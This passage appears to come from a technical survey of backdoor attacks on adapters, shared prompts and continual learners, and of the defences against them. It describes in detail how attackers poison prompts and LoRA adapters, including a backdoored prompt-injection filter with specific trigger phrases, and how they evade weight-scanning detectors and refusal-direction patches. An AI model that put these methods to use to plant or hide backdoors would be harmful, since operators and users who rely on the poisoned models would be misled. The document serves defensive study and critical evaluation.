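The attacker begins by making a small patch that moves image features towards the target class. If $f_I$ is the clean image encoder, $x^\delta$ a picture with the patch and $z_t$ the text features of the target class, the attacker minimises

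$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\big(f_I(x^\delta),\, z_t\big)\right]$$

A second loss makes the features in the encoder's inner layers resemble the average features of real images of the target class. The attacker needs some images of that class for this. They also need to know the backbone, but they can't alter it.

During the joint training, the attacker adjusts the patch to suit each new version of the prompt. They then train their copy of the prompt so that the model classifies ordinary images correctly and assigns patched images to the target class. The server receives the prompt but not the patch.

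The prompt needs little change, as a small example shows. Suppose the text features are $(1, 0)$ for the target class and $(0, 1)$ for "cat", and an ordinary cat picture has the features $(0.1, 0.995)$. The patch moves the picture's features to $(0.7, 0.714)$, where "cat" still scores higher, at 0.714 to the target's 0.700. If the poisoned prompt turns the target's text features by about eight degrees, to $(0.99, 0.14)$, the target scores 0.79 on the patched picture and wins. The ordinary cat picture scores only 0.24 for the target and keeps its label. Without the patch, the prompt would have to move the target's text features so far that it would mislabel ordinary cats as well.

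On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, the attack succeeded 90.36% of the time, compared with 19.81% for the strongest earlier attack. Both figures are averages over nine rules for combining the contributors' prompts, most of them designed to resist malicious updates. The rise is thus a comparison between two attacks, and it depends on the choice of rules. Here are four of the nine:

| Rule for combining prompts | Strongest earlier attack (A3FL) | ShadowFPT |
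|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 64.58% | 92.41% |
| Krum, which favours updates close to the majority | 0.17% | 84.71% |
| FLAME, which groups updates and limits their size | 0.34% | 93.74% |
| Bucketing, which mixes updates before combining them | 91.64% | 92.80% |

ShadowFPT performed nearly the same as A3FL under bucketing and far better where the server screened for unusual updates. None of the earlier attacks in the comparison was designed for shared prompts. The comparison omits the attack in *BadPromptFL* (2025), which was designed for them, and the nine rules don't include SABRE-FL, a detector made for this setting.

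The attack used public ImageNet pictures to make its patch. When it used only the malicious contributor's own pictures, it still succeeded 84.28% of the time. It also succeeded at least 94% of the time on each of the three datasets when the prompts were on CLIP's image side or on both its image and text sides.

Under the attack by Zhai and colleagues, normal accuracy on Caltech101 was 87.67%, compared with 88.49% under A3FL, another attack. On a set of flower photographs with text prompts, it was 60.85%, compared with 66.63%. Zhai and colleagues compare their attack only with other attacks, so it is unknown how much it reduces accuracy relative to a federation with no attacker.

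The ShadowFPT paper plots all the contributors' prompts in two dimensions to show that the malicious prompt looks ordinary. ShadowFPT's prompt lies near the centre of the honest group, while those of earlier attacks stand apart. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences in other directions, and this one covers only plain averaging. The results under Krum and FLAME are stronger evidence. The attacker may also benefit when contributors have separate classes, because honest prompts are then more likely to differ from one another.

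### Does the patch need a poisoned prompt?

Part of the attack works without any poisoning. On Caltech101, the patch made before joint training succeeded 49.75% of the time when the attacker did not poison the prompt. Under Krum, the rate was 25.17%. By the definition used here, this part is an adversarial perturbation against clean CLIP, and excluding the malicious contributor would not prevent it.

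The full attack adds 40.61 percentage points, but this figure doesn't isolate the backdoor's effect. The comparison seems to remove both the poisoning of the prompt and the repeated adjustment of the patch. An adjusted patch might succeed more than half the time on an unpoisoned prompt. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could apply the final patch from a full attack to a prompt trained only by honest contributors.

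### Training rounds and successive tasks

In each of ShadowFPT's 20 rounds, the contributors train on all 20 groups of classes rather than treating each group as a separate task, so the prompt never has to retain old classes without their data.

The attacker also returns in every round, which counteracts dilution. Consider one number in the prompt that starts at 0, and suppose the attacker always sends back 1 while the 19 honest contributors return the value they received. Plain averaging gives 0.05 after the first round and 0.0975 after the second. After 20 rounds, the value is

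$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If the attacker took part only once, it would stay at 0.05, or fall if honest training counteracted it. A one-time merge of 20 modules is closer to this single-participation case, which is why LoBAM has to amplify its poison and ShadowFPT may not need to.

Part of the result should carry over to a sequence of tasks. If the prompts affect only text, a patched image has the same features after every task. The patch could therefore still work with later prompts that the attacker never touched, as long as the target class remains among the possible answers. The model could instead assign patched images to a new class if its text features matched them better. With prompts on the image side, later training can change the image features too, so the patch is less certain to keep working.

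ShadowFPT doesn't measure whether the poisoned prompt keeps its effect after the attacker leaves. To find out, experimenters could remove the malicious contributor partway through, introduce new classes in later tasks without the old data, and test the final patch after each task. They would also need to test the same patch on an honestly trained prompt as a control.

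## Checking and repairing supplied modules

An operator can check a supplied adapter by examining its weights or running it on test inputs, and can sometimes repair a suspect one. If the backbone is trustworthy, any backdoor must be in the supplied part, which is small enough to examine in full.

### Training a classifier on adapter weights

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and poisoned adapters, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart. The adapters cover several language models and kinds of low-rank training, and the triggers in the poisoned ones range from rare words to a biblical writing style.

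The classifier's input is the product $BA$ for two of the four weight matrices in each attention layer. The product has the same shape whatever the rank, so one classifier can accept adapters of different ranks. For Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the input is a stack of 64 matrices, each 4,096 by 4,096. A convolutional layer condenses the stack, and a small network labels the adapter clean or poisoned. The operator does not have to run the language model or know the trigger.

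PEFTGuard correctly labelled between 98.3% and 100% of Llama 2 adapters when its training set included the same kind of attack. It was also 99.67% accurate on adapters for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with a white square as the trigger. MNTD, the detector that gave mixed results on BadBone, was only 51% accurate on one set of Llama 2 adapters that PEFTGuard classified perfectly.

Accuracy was much lower on unfamiliar attacks. Classifiers trained on one attack and tested on another were usually right 50 to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but their scores were more informative than their accuracy suggests. A classifier trained on fixed-sentence triggers was only 64.33% accurate on biblical-style triggers, but its AUC, the probability that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one, was 0.965. It ranked most adapters correctly, and its accuracy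 was low because its cut-off was in the wrong place. An operator might be able to correct the cut-off with clean adapters alone, by raising an alarm at any score higher than nearly all of theirs. Sun and colleagues instead averaged the weights of three classifiers, each trained on three attacks at once, which gave 90 to 95% accuracy on the fourth attack.

The classifier also failed on AdaLoRA, a method that adjusts an adapter's rank during training. A classifier trained on ordinary low-rank updates had an AUC of zero on AdaLoRA adapters, meaning it rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one. The patterns it had learned from ordinary updates were therefore not a general sign of a backdoor.

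Sun and colleagues also tested whether attackers could avoid detection by adjusting a finished adapter's weights. Adding random noise never worked. A more capable attacker trains a copy of the detector, which is realistic because PADBench is public, and searches for weight changes that evade it. One such attack evaded PEFTGuard every time and left clean accuracy at 96.9%. The backdoor's average success rate fell from 99.9% to 45.5%, which Sun and colleagues consider a substantial loss for the attacker. However, the standard deviation was 48.1 points, close to the maximum possible with that average. If this describes variation between adapters, the backdoor remained almost intact in some and disappeared in others. An attacker could then test the adapters and publish only those in which the backdoor still worked.

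A backbone with matrices of a different size needs a new classifier. This is less of a burden for a continual learner because it keeps the same backbone. In one test, training on 100 adapters was enough for the classifier to reach 97% accuracy.

### Summarising an update by its singular values

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduce each update to five statistics. Four depend on the update's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. The researchers expect a backdoor to concentrate the update in one direction because it is a simple link between a trigger and a response.

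Suppose two updates each have two singular values, 5 and 5 for the first and 7 and 1 for the second. In the formulas below, $\pi_i$ is each value's share of their sum:

| Statistic | Formula | Values 5 and 5 | Values 7 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | $\sigma_1$ | 5 | 7 |
| Overall size (Frobenius norm) | $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$ | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Share of the largest | $\sigma_1 / (\sigma_1 + \sigma_2)$ | 0.50 | 0.875 |
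| Entropy | $-\sum_i \pi_i \ln \pi_i$ | 0.69 | 0.38 |

The updates have the same overall size, but the second is more concentrated, which gives it a higher share and a lower entropy. The fifth statistic, kurtosis, is high when a few matrix entries are much larger than the rest. It depends on the individual entries, so the singular values are not enough to calculate it.

The method calculates these statistics for the four attention matrices in one late layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression, fitted to 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each language model, combines them into a score. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the method on three language models with 2 to 3 billion weights, using another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each. It classified all 300 adapters correctly.

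These results are less conclusive than they look. The poisoned test adapters had the same two triggers and range of poison rates as those used for fitting, so the experiment doesn't test unfamiliar attacks. The adapters also seem to have changed only the layer that the method examines, whereas adapters normally change many. And with 50 clean adapters per backbone, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5.8% would still raise no false alarms about one time in twenty. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, and acknowledge that an attacker who did might spread the backdoor over more directions.

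Both this method and PEFTGuard examine only attention weights. In the merging attack by Liu and colleagues, the backdoor was in the feed-forward layers, and the attention weights could come entirely from a clean adapter. In that case, neither detector could find the backdoor unless the operator extended it to the feed-forward weights.

### What a poisoned adapter responds to

Running an adapter can reveal a backdoor only if a test input activates it. Lelle (2026) found in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that the exact trigger may not be necessary. The study's adapters turn a small language model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, into a security filter that labels requests as benign or as prompt injections (attempts to slip unauthorised instructions into an AI system). The backdoor is meant to make the filter label an injection as benign when the injection begins with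 the trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard.

Lelle added different numbers of poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. In the range where the backdoor began to work, each number had three training runs with different random seeds. The seed determined which examples Lelle poisoned, the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data:

| Poisoned examples added | Share of training data | Average attack success | Standard deviation between runs |
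|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.7% | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 20 | 3.5% | 72.8% | 17.1 points |
| 22 | 3.9% | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
| 23 | 4.0% | 91.7% | 2.4 points |

With ten or fewer poisoned examples, the attack almost never worked. Clean accuracy stayed between about 94% and 97% throughout, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack.

The amount of poison needed depends on the model and the adapter. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 15 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 96.1%, but with five examples the three runs ranged from 3.3% to 58.3%. On the smaller model, 25 examples produced a fully reliable backdoor in a rank-16 adapter but only 52.8% success at rank 8. Because runs at the same setting can vary widely, a study that trains one adapter per setting could easily overestimate or underestimate an attack.

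The small Qwen model had learned to respond mainly to "RFC". With 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFC sections activated the backdoor 96% of the time, while similar citations of other standards did so only 17% of the time. When Lelle trained Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) on the same kind of poisoned data, the model learned to respond to "per" instead. In the two adapters with a strong backdoor, prefixes that began with those letters, including the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", worked 84 to 90% of the time on average, and other prefixes worked no more than 10% of the time. Even someone who knew the trigger could not have predicted which part of it each model would use.

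Lelle uses this tendency to search for backdoors. The defender puts each of 21 prefixes in front of known injections and records how often the filter labels them benign. If $r_p$ is the success rate for prefix $p$ and $\bar{r}$ is the average over all the prefixes, the two warning signs are a high $\bar{r}$ and a large gap:

$$\text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \bar{r}$$

Suppose there are four prefixes. If one always works and the others never do, the average success rate is 25% and the gap between the best prefix and the average is 75 points. If each works 60% of the time, the average is 60% and the gap is zero. The gap is therefore useful for detecting backdoors that respond to few phrases, and the average for those that respond to many.

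When the prefixes included other RFC citations but not the trigger itself, each measure separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones. When the prefixes included no RFC citations, the gap identified 25 of the 30 and the average 26, with no false alarms. All the missed adapters were trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, a range in which the backdoor itself was unreliable.

A second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", was much harder to find. It worked 67 to 90% of the time, and close variants also worked, but unrelated prefixes had almost no effect. Without a related prefix, the gaps were 1.9 to 3.1 points for poisoned adapters and 2.9 for a clean one. The averages were slightly more useful, at 0.8 to 1.9% for poisoned adapters and 0.4% for the clean one. An attacker can apparently avoid this kind of probing by choosing a long phrase of common words, though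 the trigger then works less reliably.

The defender must also know which error to count. This is obvious for a security filter with two labels, but in a class-incremental system the operator would have to check, for each class, whether a prefix or a pattern added to an image pushes many inputs towards it.

### Probing compared with scanning weights

Lelle calculated 19 weight statistics for the same adapters. The best measured how much the size of the update varied across the 196 matrices the adapter changed. On the small Qwen model it separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly, but it did poorly on the other two backbones. Probing worked on all three with the same alarm threshold:

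| Backbone | AUC of the weight statistic | Adapters flagged by probing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 1.000 | 30 of 30 poisoned, 0 of 4 clean |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 0.645 | 6 of 6 poisoned, 0 of 1 clean |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 0.556 | 3 of 3 poisoned, 0 of 1 clean |

On the small Qwen model, poisoning raised the weight statistic by about four times the usual variation between clean adapters. On the larger model, the rise was only about a quarter of that variation, so the random seed affected the statistic more than poisoning did. The statistic also depended on adapter rank, so a threshold fitted to rank-16 adapters missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter.

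Four other statistics separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but that comparison included only three clean adapters and three poisoned ones. There are 20 ways to choose three adapters from six, so a statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank the three poisoned ones highest 5% of the time. With 19 statistics to choose from, a few perfect scores are weak evidence that those statistics detect poisoning.

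Lelle rejects the idea that backdoors concentrate an update in a few directions, because several measures of concentration did little better than chance. In tests by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, however, concentration was more informative than overall size. Lelle's own data also partly support the idea, since entropy in the feed-forward layers had an AUC of 0.917 and was lower in poisoned adapters, as the concentration hypothesis predicts. The studies used different tasks, and Lelle's adapters changed the feed-forward layers, where most of the growth in size appeared. A weight statistic that works for one kind of adapter needs to be tested again on another.

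*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) also found that running the model was more effective. The backdoor made a very small language model, with 270 million weights, write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. A large language model reviewed each adapter using a description of its intended change and a page listing the words that the weight change affected most. It flagged none of the 48 poisoned adapters.

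When the page instead listed words that the adapter made more likely on six ordinary tasks, the reviewer flagged 41 of the backdoored adapters and one of 48 clean ones. These tasks didn't contain the trigger, so training on the backdoor must have slightly raised the probability of the attacker's output even without it. A defender who can't guess the trigger can look for this leak instead. Bulut didn't test adapters trained to suppress it.

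### When poisoned adapters are rare

Most of these tests use similar numbers of clean and poisoned adapters, or more poisoned than clean. Poisoned adapters are probably rare in a public collection, so most alarms there may be false even if the detector is good.

Suppose a site hosts 10,000 adapters and 10 of them are poisoned. A detector catches 99% of poisoned adapters and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. (These rates are invented.) The expected number of alarms is

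$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 9{,}990 = 9.9 + 99.9 \approx 110$$

Only about 10 of the 110 flagged adapters, or 9%, are poisoned. On a test set where half the adapters were poisoned, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

The false-alarm rate therefore matters more than the last few points of sensitivity, and measuring it takes many clean adapters. The perfect score on 50 clean adapters doesn't rule out a rate of 5.8%, which would produce about 580 false alarms in this collection. Bulut's main experiment provides a better estimate because it included 320 clean models, although these were fully fine-tuned rather than low-rank adapters. The reviewer wrongly flagged seven of them, or 2.2%, and caught 40 of 47 poisoned ones. At those rates, it would flag about 219 clean models in the collection and eight or nine poisoned ones.

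A second detector can reduce false alarms. If it had the same invented rates and made independent errors, applying it to the 110 flagged adapters would leave about ten poisoned ones and one clean one. But real detectors may make the same mistakes, for instance by both flagging a clean adapter for an unusual task. Lelle instead raises an alarm if either probing or weight scanning gives a warning, which catches more backdoors but would produce nearly 200 false alarms in this example.

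An operator choosing among many similar adapters can reject a flagged one without investigating it and use another. A hosting site needs much stronger evidence before it removes an adapter or accuses its publisher.

### Repairing a suspect adapter

Sun and colleagues tested several repairs on a Llama 2 adapter for classifying film reviews, using 2,500 clean examples per class. Further training on clean data cut the attack success rate from 100% to 9.80%, but also reduced accuracy from 96.88% to 93.92%. Fine-mixing, which blends the adapted weights with those of the clean backbone before the extra training, cut the attack success rate to 7.20% and left accuracy at 96.12%. The rate without an attack was 4.60%, so little of the backdoor's effect remained. The test covered only one task and a fixed-sentence trigger.

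*LoRA-Patch* corrects a language model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the adapter's weights. It targets backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests. The defender gives harmful and harmless requests to the trusted backbone, without the adapter, and subtracts the average activity on the harmless requests from the average on the harmful ones. The difference is the model's "refusal direction". The defender then repeats the measurement with the adapter attached. In the paper's Llama 3.1 comparison, the direction moved much further with five poisoned adapters than with a clean one.

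Let $b$ be the backbone's refusal direction in one layer, scaled to length 1, and let $o$ be the part of the adapted model's direction that is perpendicular to $b$, also scaled to length 1. At each of the last eight layers, the patch changes the activity $h$ to

$$h' = h + 1.1\,b + 0.6\,o$$

For example, if the backbone's direction is $(1, 0)$ and the adapted model's is $(0.6, 0.8)$, then $o$ is $(0, 1)$ and the patch adds $(1.1, 0.6)$. This pushes mostly towards the original refusal direction, with a smaller push along $o$ to account for how the adapter has changed it.

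The experiments covered five attacks (BadNets, VPI, Sleeper, CTBA and MTBA), whose triggers range from a fixed word to combinations of several. The table gives attack success averaged over all five:

| Backbone | Maths adapters, unpatched | Maths adapters, patched | Common-sense adapters, unpatched | Common-sense adapters, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 76.8% | 39.0% | 73.5% | 42.0% |
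| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 73.7% | 40.2% | 75.4% | 60.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 78.2% | 50.1% | 78.6% | 71.1% |

Three other defences barely helped. Attack success on the maths adapters still averaged between 72% and 80% after clean fine-tuning, pruning or CROW, which retrains the model with a consistency penalty. The patch lowered accuracy on maths problems by 1.4 to 2.3 points. Building it took less than 20 seconds for every model and adapter tested, and 14.79 seconds in the timing test on Llama 3.

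This patch takes little compute and reduces the risk, but many triggered requests still succeed. It adds the same vector for every input, so it probably makes the model more likely to refuse in general without removing the link between the trigger and the harmful output. There is little reason to expect it to stop a backdoor that changes an image label or a film-review rating. The choice of layers also matters, since applying the patch to every layer of Llama 3 reduced maths accuracy to zero.

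An attacker who knows about the defence can weaken it by training the adapter to keep the original refusal direction. On Llama 3, patching reduced the average attack success rate from about 79% to 62% for these adapters, compared with a reduction from about 79% to 35% for ordinary ones.

LoRA-Patch assumes that the backbone is clean. If an attacker had tampered with it, the defender would be steering the model towards a compromised reference. Obliviate assumes that the backbone may be compromised and protects a new module from it. An operator who downloads both the backbone and the module from strangers can't rely on either defence alone.

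### Screening contributors to a shared prompt

Federated prompt learning needs a different kind of check because the server receives new prompts in every round. In *SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025), each contributor sends its prompt along with CLIP's features for its training images. A small network, trained in advance on clean and triggered images from Caltech101, scores how likely each set of features is to come from an image with a trigger. The server averages these scores for each contributor and discards the prompts from the $m$ most suspicious contributors, where $m$ is the server's estimate of how many are malicious.

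The attackers in the main experiments made up a quarter of the contributors. They added faint noise to some of their images and gave these the target label. The table compares attack success under SABRE-FL with plain averaging and with FLAME, which screens the prompts themselves:

| Images | Plain averaging | FLAME | SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 41.7% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| Pets | 16.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
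| Textures | 34.8% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Aircraft | 93.9% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| Food | 20.6% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

With SABRE-FL, clean accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of its level under plain averaging. In a test with 32 contributors, attack success on aircraft was still 24.7%. The defence failed when contributors had very different mixtures of aircraft classes. In the most uneven case, attack success was 89.6% with SABRE-FL and 81.3% without it. The server may have been discarding prompts from honest contributors with unusual data, which would give the malicious prompts more weight.

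Malicious prompts can also look ordinary enough to go undetected, as ShadowFPT's did against FLAME most of the time. SABRE-FL avoids this problem by never examining the prompts, but it relies on malicious contributors to send the features of the images they actually trained on. When a prompt affects only text, it doesn't change those features. A malicious contributor could therefore train a prompt on triggered images and send the server features from clean ones, and the detector would find nothing. Khan and colleagues study contributors who poison their data and leave direct manipulation of the prompt to future work.

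### When adapters build on one another

None of these studies tested adapters that had accumulated over a sequence of tasks. The detectors examine one adapter or one fine-tuned model at a time, LoRA-Patch repairs a single adapter, and SABRE-FL screens contributors who are learning the same classes.

Weight scans could easily become unreliable as adapter updates accumulate. If O-LoRA adds ten updates of rank 8, their sum can have a rank of up to 80, and Lelle's thresholds did not transfer even from rank 16 to rank 32. In a library such as GRAFT's, a new adapter may be the result of several rounds of training by different people, while the detectors were trained on adapters that had each gone through a single round. An operator would do better to scan each adapter before adding it to others or training it further.

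The operator would have to probe the whole system again after each task to catch combinations like SWARM's and changes in routing. The number of probes grows with the number of tasks and the number of possible triggers.

Keeping an unmodified copy of every adapter would also help. If a better detector appears after the tenth task, the operator can scan all ten original files.

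## Filtering poisoned data and routing inputs between task modules

An operator who trains modules on supplied data can also try to remove the poisoned examples before a module learns from them. A learner without replay has only one chance to do this. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin et al., September 2026) describes a defence for this situation. The defence filters each task's training images, then routes inputs using a rule that should be hard to influence with a trigger.

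### How the defence works

The backbone is a frozen public vision transformer. Each task has its own module, which consists of one small layer that transforms the backbone's features and a classifier that uses both the original and transformed features. A module adds about 0.5 million weights to the backbone's 86 million, and the system freezes the module when its task ends.

When a task's images arrive, the system first marks as suspect any image whose label is not one of the task's classes. It then scales the backbone's features for each remaining image to length 1 and divides each class into two clusters. Lin and colleagues expect images with the same trigger to form a tight cluster and ordinary images to vary more, so the system keeps the more spread-out cluster and marks the more compact one as suspect.

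Some clean classes also split into two clusters. To avoid throwing away half of such a class, the system keeps all of it if the smaller cluster has more than 35% of the class's images and the class is at most 1.5 times the size of the task's median class.

The new module trains for five passes on the remaining images. The system then tries to recover the suspect images. It relabels each one with the prediction of the most confident module, and accepts it if its features are close enough to a reference for that class. The new module then trains for one more pass on the kept and recovered images together. A triggered picture of a fox that an attacker labelled "apple" may return to the training set labelled "fox", which would teach the module to ignore the trigger.

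The system also stores the average backbone features of each class, called a prototype. At test time, it finds the prototype nearest to the image's features and uses the module that learned that class.

### Results on three datasets

Lin and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks, CIFAR-100 into ten and Tiny-ImageNet into twenty, and poisoned 5% of the images in every task. They used three attacks that relabeled the poisoned images as the target class: BadNets with a small white square as the trigger, the latent task backdoor of Guo and colleagues, and CBACL (Controllable Backdoor Attack in Continual Learning). CBACL blends a pattern into the whole image at 20% strength and adds a loss term that pulls the features of poisoned images into a tight group near the target class, so that later training is less likely to erase the backdoor.

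Attack success after the last task, averaged over the test images of all tasks, was close to zero:

| Dataset | BadNets | Latent task backdoor | CBACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37% | 0.31% | 0.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.07% | 0.12% | 0.45% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.15% | 1.20% | 0.50% |

Clean accuracy was between 90.94% and 99.17%, at most 2.3 points below its level without poison.

A separate experiment on CIFAR-100 with BadNets removed parts of the defence and averaged three training runs:

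| Version | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules, no defence | 89.87% | 27.54% |
| Filter and relabelling, no separate modules | 34.98% | 0.10% |
| Separate modules and filter, no relabelling | 91.36% | 0.14% |
| Full method | 91.16% | 0.08% |

Nearly all the accuracy comes from the separate modules, and the filter provides nearly all the protection. The undefended learner is also a useful control for the claim that freezing a task's module preserves a backdoor. But because every task contained new poisoned data, the 27.54% doesn't measure how well a backdoor from one task would persist or spread.

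A success rate of 27.54% is low for an undefended learner. In the prompt-pool experiments, the optimised trigger usually had a success rate above 93%. BadNets may be weak here because a small white square hardly changes the frozen backbone's features, which leaves the module little to learn from. Some replay methods with no backdoor defence also resisted BadNets, including ER-ACE, where the attack success rate was 0.84% on CIFAR-100.

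Freezing the backbone probably also weakens the other two attacks. The latent task backdoor targets neurons that later tasks don't change, and CBACL reshapes the network's features. With a frozen backbone, both can act only on the small module and its classifier. The filter clusters features from the frozen backbone, so CBACL's extra loss term can't affect the clustering.

The comparisons with eleven other methods are less reliable. The main results come from one training run each, and the full method trained for six passes over the data while the others were set to train for one. Some entries also look like copying errors. On Tiny-ImageNet with CBACL, DER++ and AFLC have the same accuracy (54.17%) and attack success rate (43.91%). RGAN has the same pair of values, 65.29% and 54.77%, for CBACL on CIFAR-10 and for the latent task backdoor on CIFAR-100. It is also hard to explain why ordinary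 fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 reached 39.19% accuracy on clean data but 74.44% when BadNets had poisoned the data.

The figures for the defence aren't fully consistent either. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with BadNets is 99.10% in the main results, but about 92 to 94% when Lin and colleagues varied the settings with the same dataset, attack and poison rate. Attack success was below 1% at most of those settings, so the protection seems more consistent than the accuracy.

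### What the label check and the clustering catch

Much of the protection may come from the simple label check. In one diagnostic test on CIFAR-10, the target was class 0, which belongs to the first task, and the attacker also poisoned the four later tasks. Every relabelled image in those later tasks had a label from outside its task, so the label check could flag it without clustering. If the CIFAR-100 experiments also used a single target class, the label check would catch all the relabelled images in nine of the ten tasks.

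An attacker can avoid this check by choosing a target class within each task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues did this earlier in *Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (2023), relabelling poisoned images as the first class of whichever task they poisoned. The defence would then depend on clustering in every task.

The task that contains the target class is therefore the most informative. In CIFAR-100, each task has 5,000 training images, 500 for each of its ten classes, and the attacker poisons 250 of them. Suppose 25 come from each class and the target is "apple". The 25 apples keep their label, and the attacker relabels the other 225 images as apples. The apple class now has 725 images, 250 of them with the trigger, while every other class has 475.

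If the clustering separates the triggered images perfectly, the smaller cluster has 250 of the apple class's 725 images, or 34.5%. The class is also larger than the limit of $1.5 \times 475 = 712.5$ images. It therefore narrowly fails both conditions for being kept whole, and the system discards a cluster if a class fails either one.

At a poison rate of 4%, the result would depend more on the quality of the clustering. The apple class would have 680 images, 200 of them triggered, and the size limit would be 720. If 40 clean apple images ended up in the cluster with the triggered ones, that cluster would have 240 of the 680 images, or 35.3%, and the system would keep the whole class, including all 200 triggered images.

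Even when the system discards a cluster, it may discard the wrong one. The 225 relabelled images come from nine different classes, and adding a small white square probably doesn't make their backbone features much more similar. They could easily be more varied than the real apple images, in which case the rule would keep the poisoned images and discard the clean ones.

The results suggest that the full method avoided this problem or corrected it later. Its average attack success rate over ten tasks was 0.08%, so the rate on any one task, including the one with the target class, was at most 0.8%. In another experiment, the filter alone gave an average of 3.22%, which could mean that the attack succeeded on as many as 32% of triggered images from one task and none from the others. The number of poisoned images the clustering caught would settle this, but Lin and colleagues don't report it.

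Clean-label poisoning avoids both the label check and the size limit because the attacker changes existing images of the target class instead of adding new ones. The supplier in *Attack On Prompt*, for example, altered 25 images in a class of about 120. If the clustering discarded 30% of the class regardless of the trigger, about 17 of the 25 would remain, and five were enough to plant a reliable backdoor in L2P. The clustering might still find the altered images if the trigger gave them unusually similar features, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

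### The separation assumption

The theorem that supports the filter assumes that clean and triggered images in the same class have clearly different features. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ be the average features of the clean and poisoned images, and let $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_p$ measure how far the images typically lie from their own average. The assumption is

$$\|\mu_c - \mu_p\| > \sigma_c + \sigma_p$$

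According to the theorem, if the averages are also far enough apart for the number of images available, the two clusters will probably match the clean and poisoned groups.

The assumption is too weak to support the conclusion. Suppose the features are single numbers, both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are slightly more than 2 apart. The assumption holds, but a boundary halfway between the averages would put almost 16% of each group on the wrong side. The proof is also circular, because it estimates each group's average as if the clustering had already sorted the images correctly. It doesn't show that the poisoned cluster will be the more compact one, either.

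Many filters assume that a network represents clean and poisoned images differently enough to separate them. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, confirmed that the two form separate clusters under a range of attacks when the network trains on the poisoned data from scratch. One explanation is that the network's response to the trigger outweighs its response to everything else in the image. The paper also introduces attacks that prevent this separation. The attacker leaves the correct labels on some triggered images, so that the trigger alone no longer predicts the target class. The attacker also uses varied, weakened triggers during training but the full trigger at test time.

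A frozen backbone doesn't learn from the poison, so it can't develop this strong response, and the filter has to separate poisoned images from clean ones by the features they already have. A fox labelled "apple" still has the features of a fox, so the filter mainly detects wrong labels. Anyone can run a public backbone, so an attacker could compute the features in advance and poison only images that already resemble the target class. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence.

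A better filter would still have to assume something about the data or the attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that without such an assumption, detecting poisoned examples is not a well-defined problem.

A poisoned backbone could break the assumption. An encoder like the one Jia and colleagues tampered with gives images with the trigger nearly the same features as a real picture of the target class. If an attacker also added fox images with the trigger to the training data and labelled them "apple", their features would match their labels and the two averages could lie close together. The clustering might still isolate these images if they were much more alike than ordinary apple images are. But an attacker who controls the backbone doesn't need to poison the task data, so there might be no poisoned examples for the filter to find.

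### Recovering suspect images

To decide whether to trust a suspect's new label, the system compares two gradients. Each shows how training would change the row of classifier weights for that class. One comes from the suspect image and the other from the class's average features. If $h$ is the vector that enters the classifier and $p$ is the probability the classifier gives to the class, the gradient for its row is

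$$\nabla = (p - 1)\,h$$

Since $p$ is less than 1, the factor $p - 1$ is negative for both the image and the reference. It changes a gradient's length but cancels out of the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\nabla, \nabla_{\text{ref}}) = \cos(h, h_{\text{ref}})$$

The test therefore measures only whether the image's features point in roughly the same direction as the reference features. For example, $h = (3, 4)$ and $h_{\text{ref}} = (4, 3)$ have a similarity of 0.96, whether the classifier is 20% or 90% confident. In a plot by Lin and colleagues, gradients separate good labels from bad ones better than feature distances do. But the gradients include the module's own features and the distances use only the backbone's, so the difference may come from the features. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend comparing both measures on the same vectors.

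The system accepts an image if 1 minus the similarity is below a threshold. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, attack success was at most 0.02% with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.3, then rose to 0.31% at 0.5 and 2.70% at 0.7. A higher threshold accepts more triggered images with wrong labels. An attacker could also manipulate the new labels, because they come from the most confident module, and a module that already contains a backdoor could be very confident about a triggered image.

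### Routing by distance

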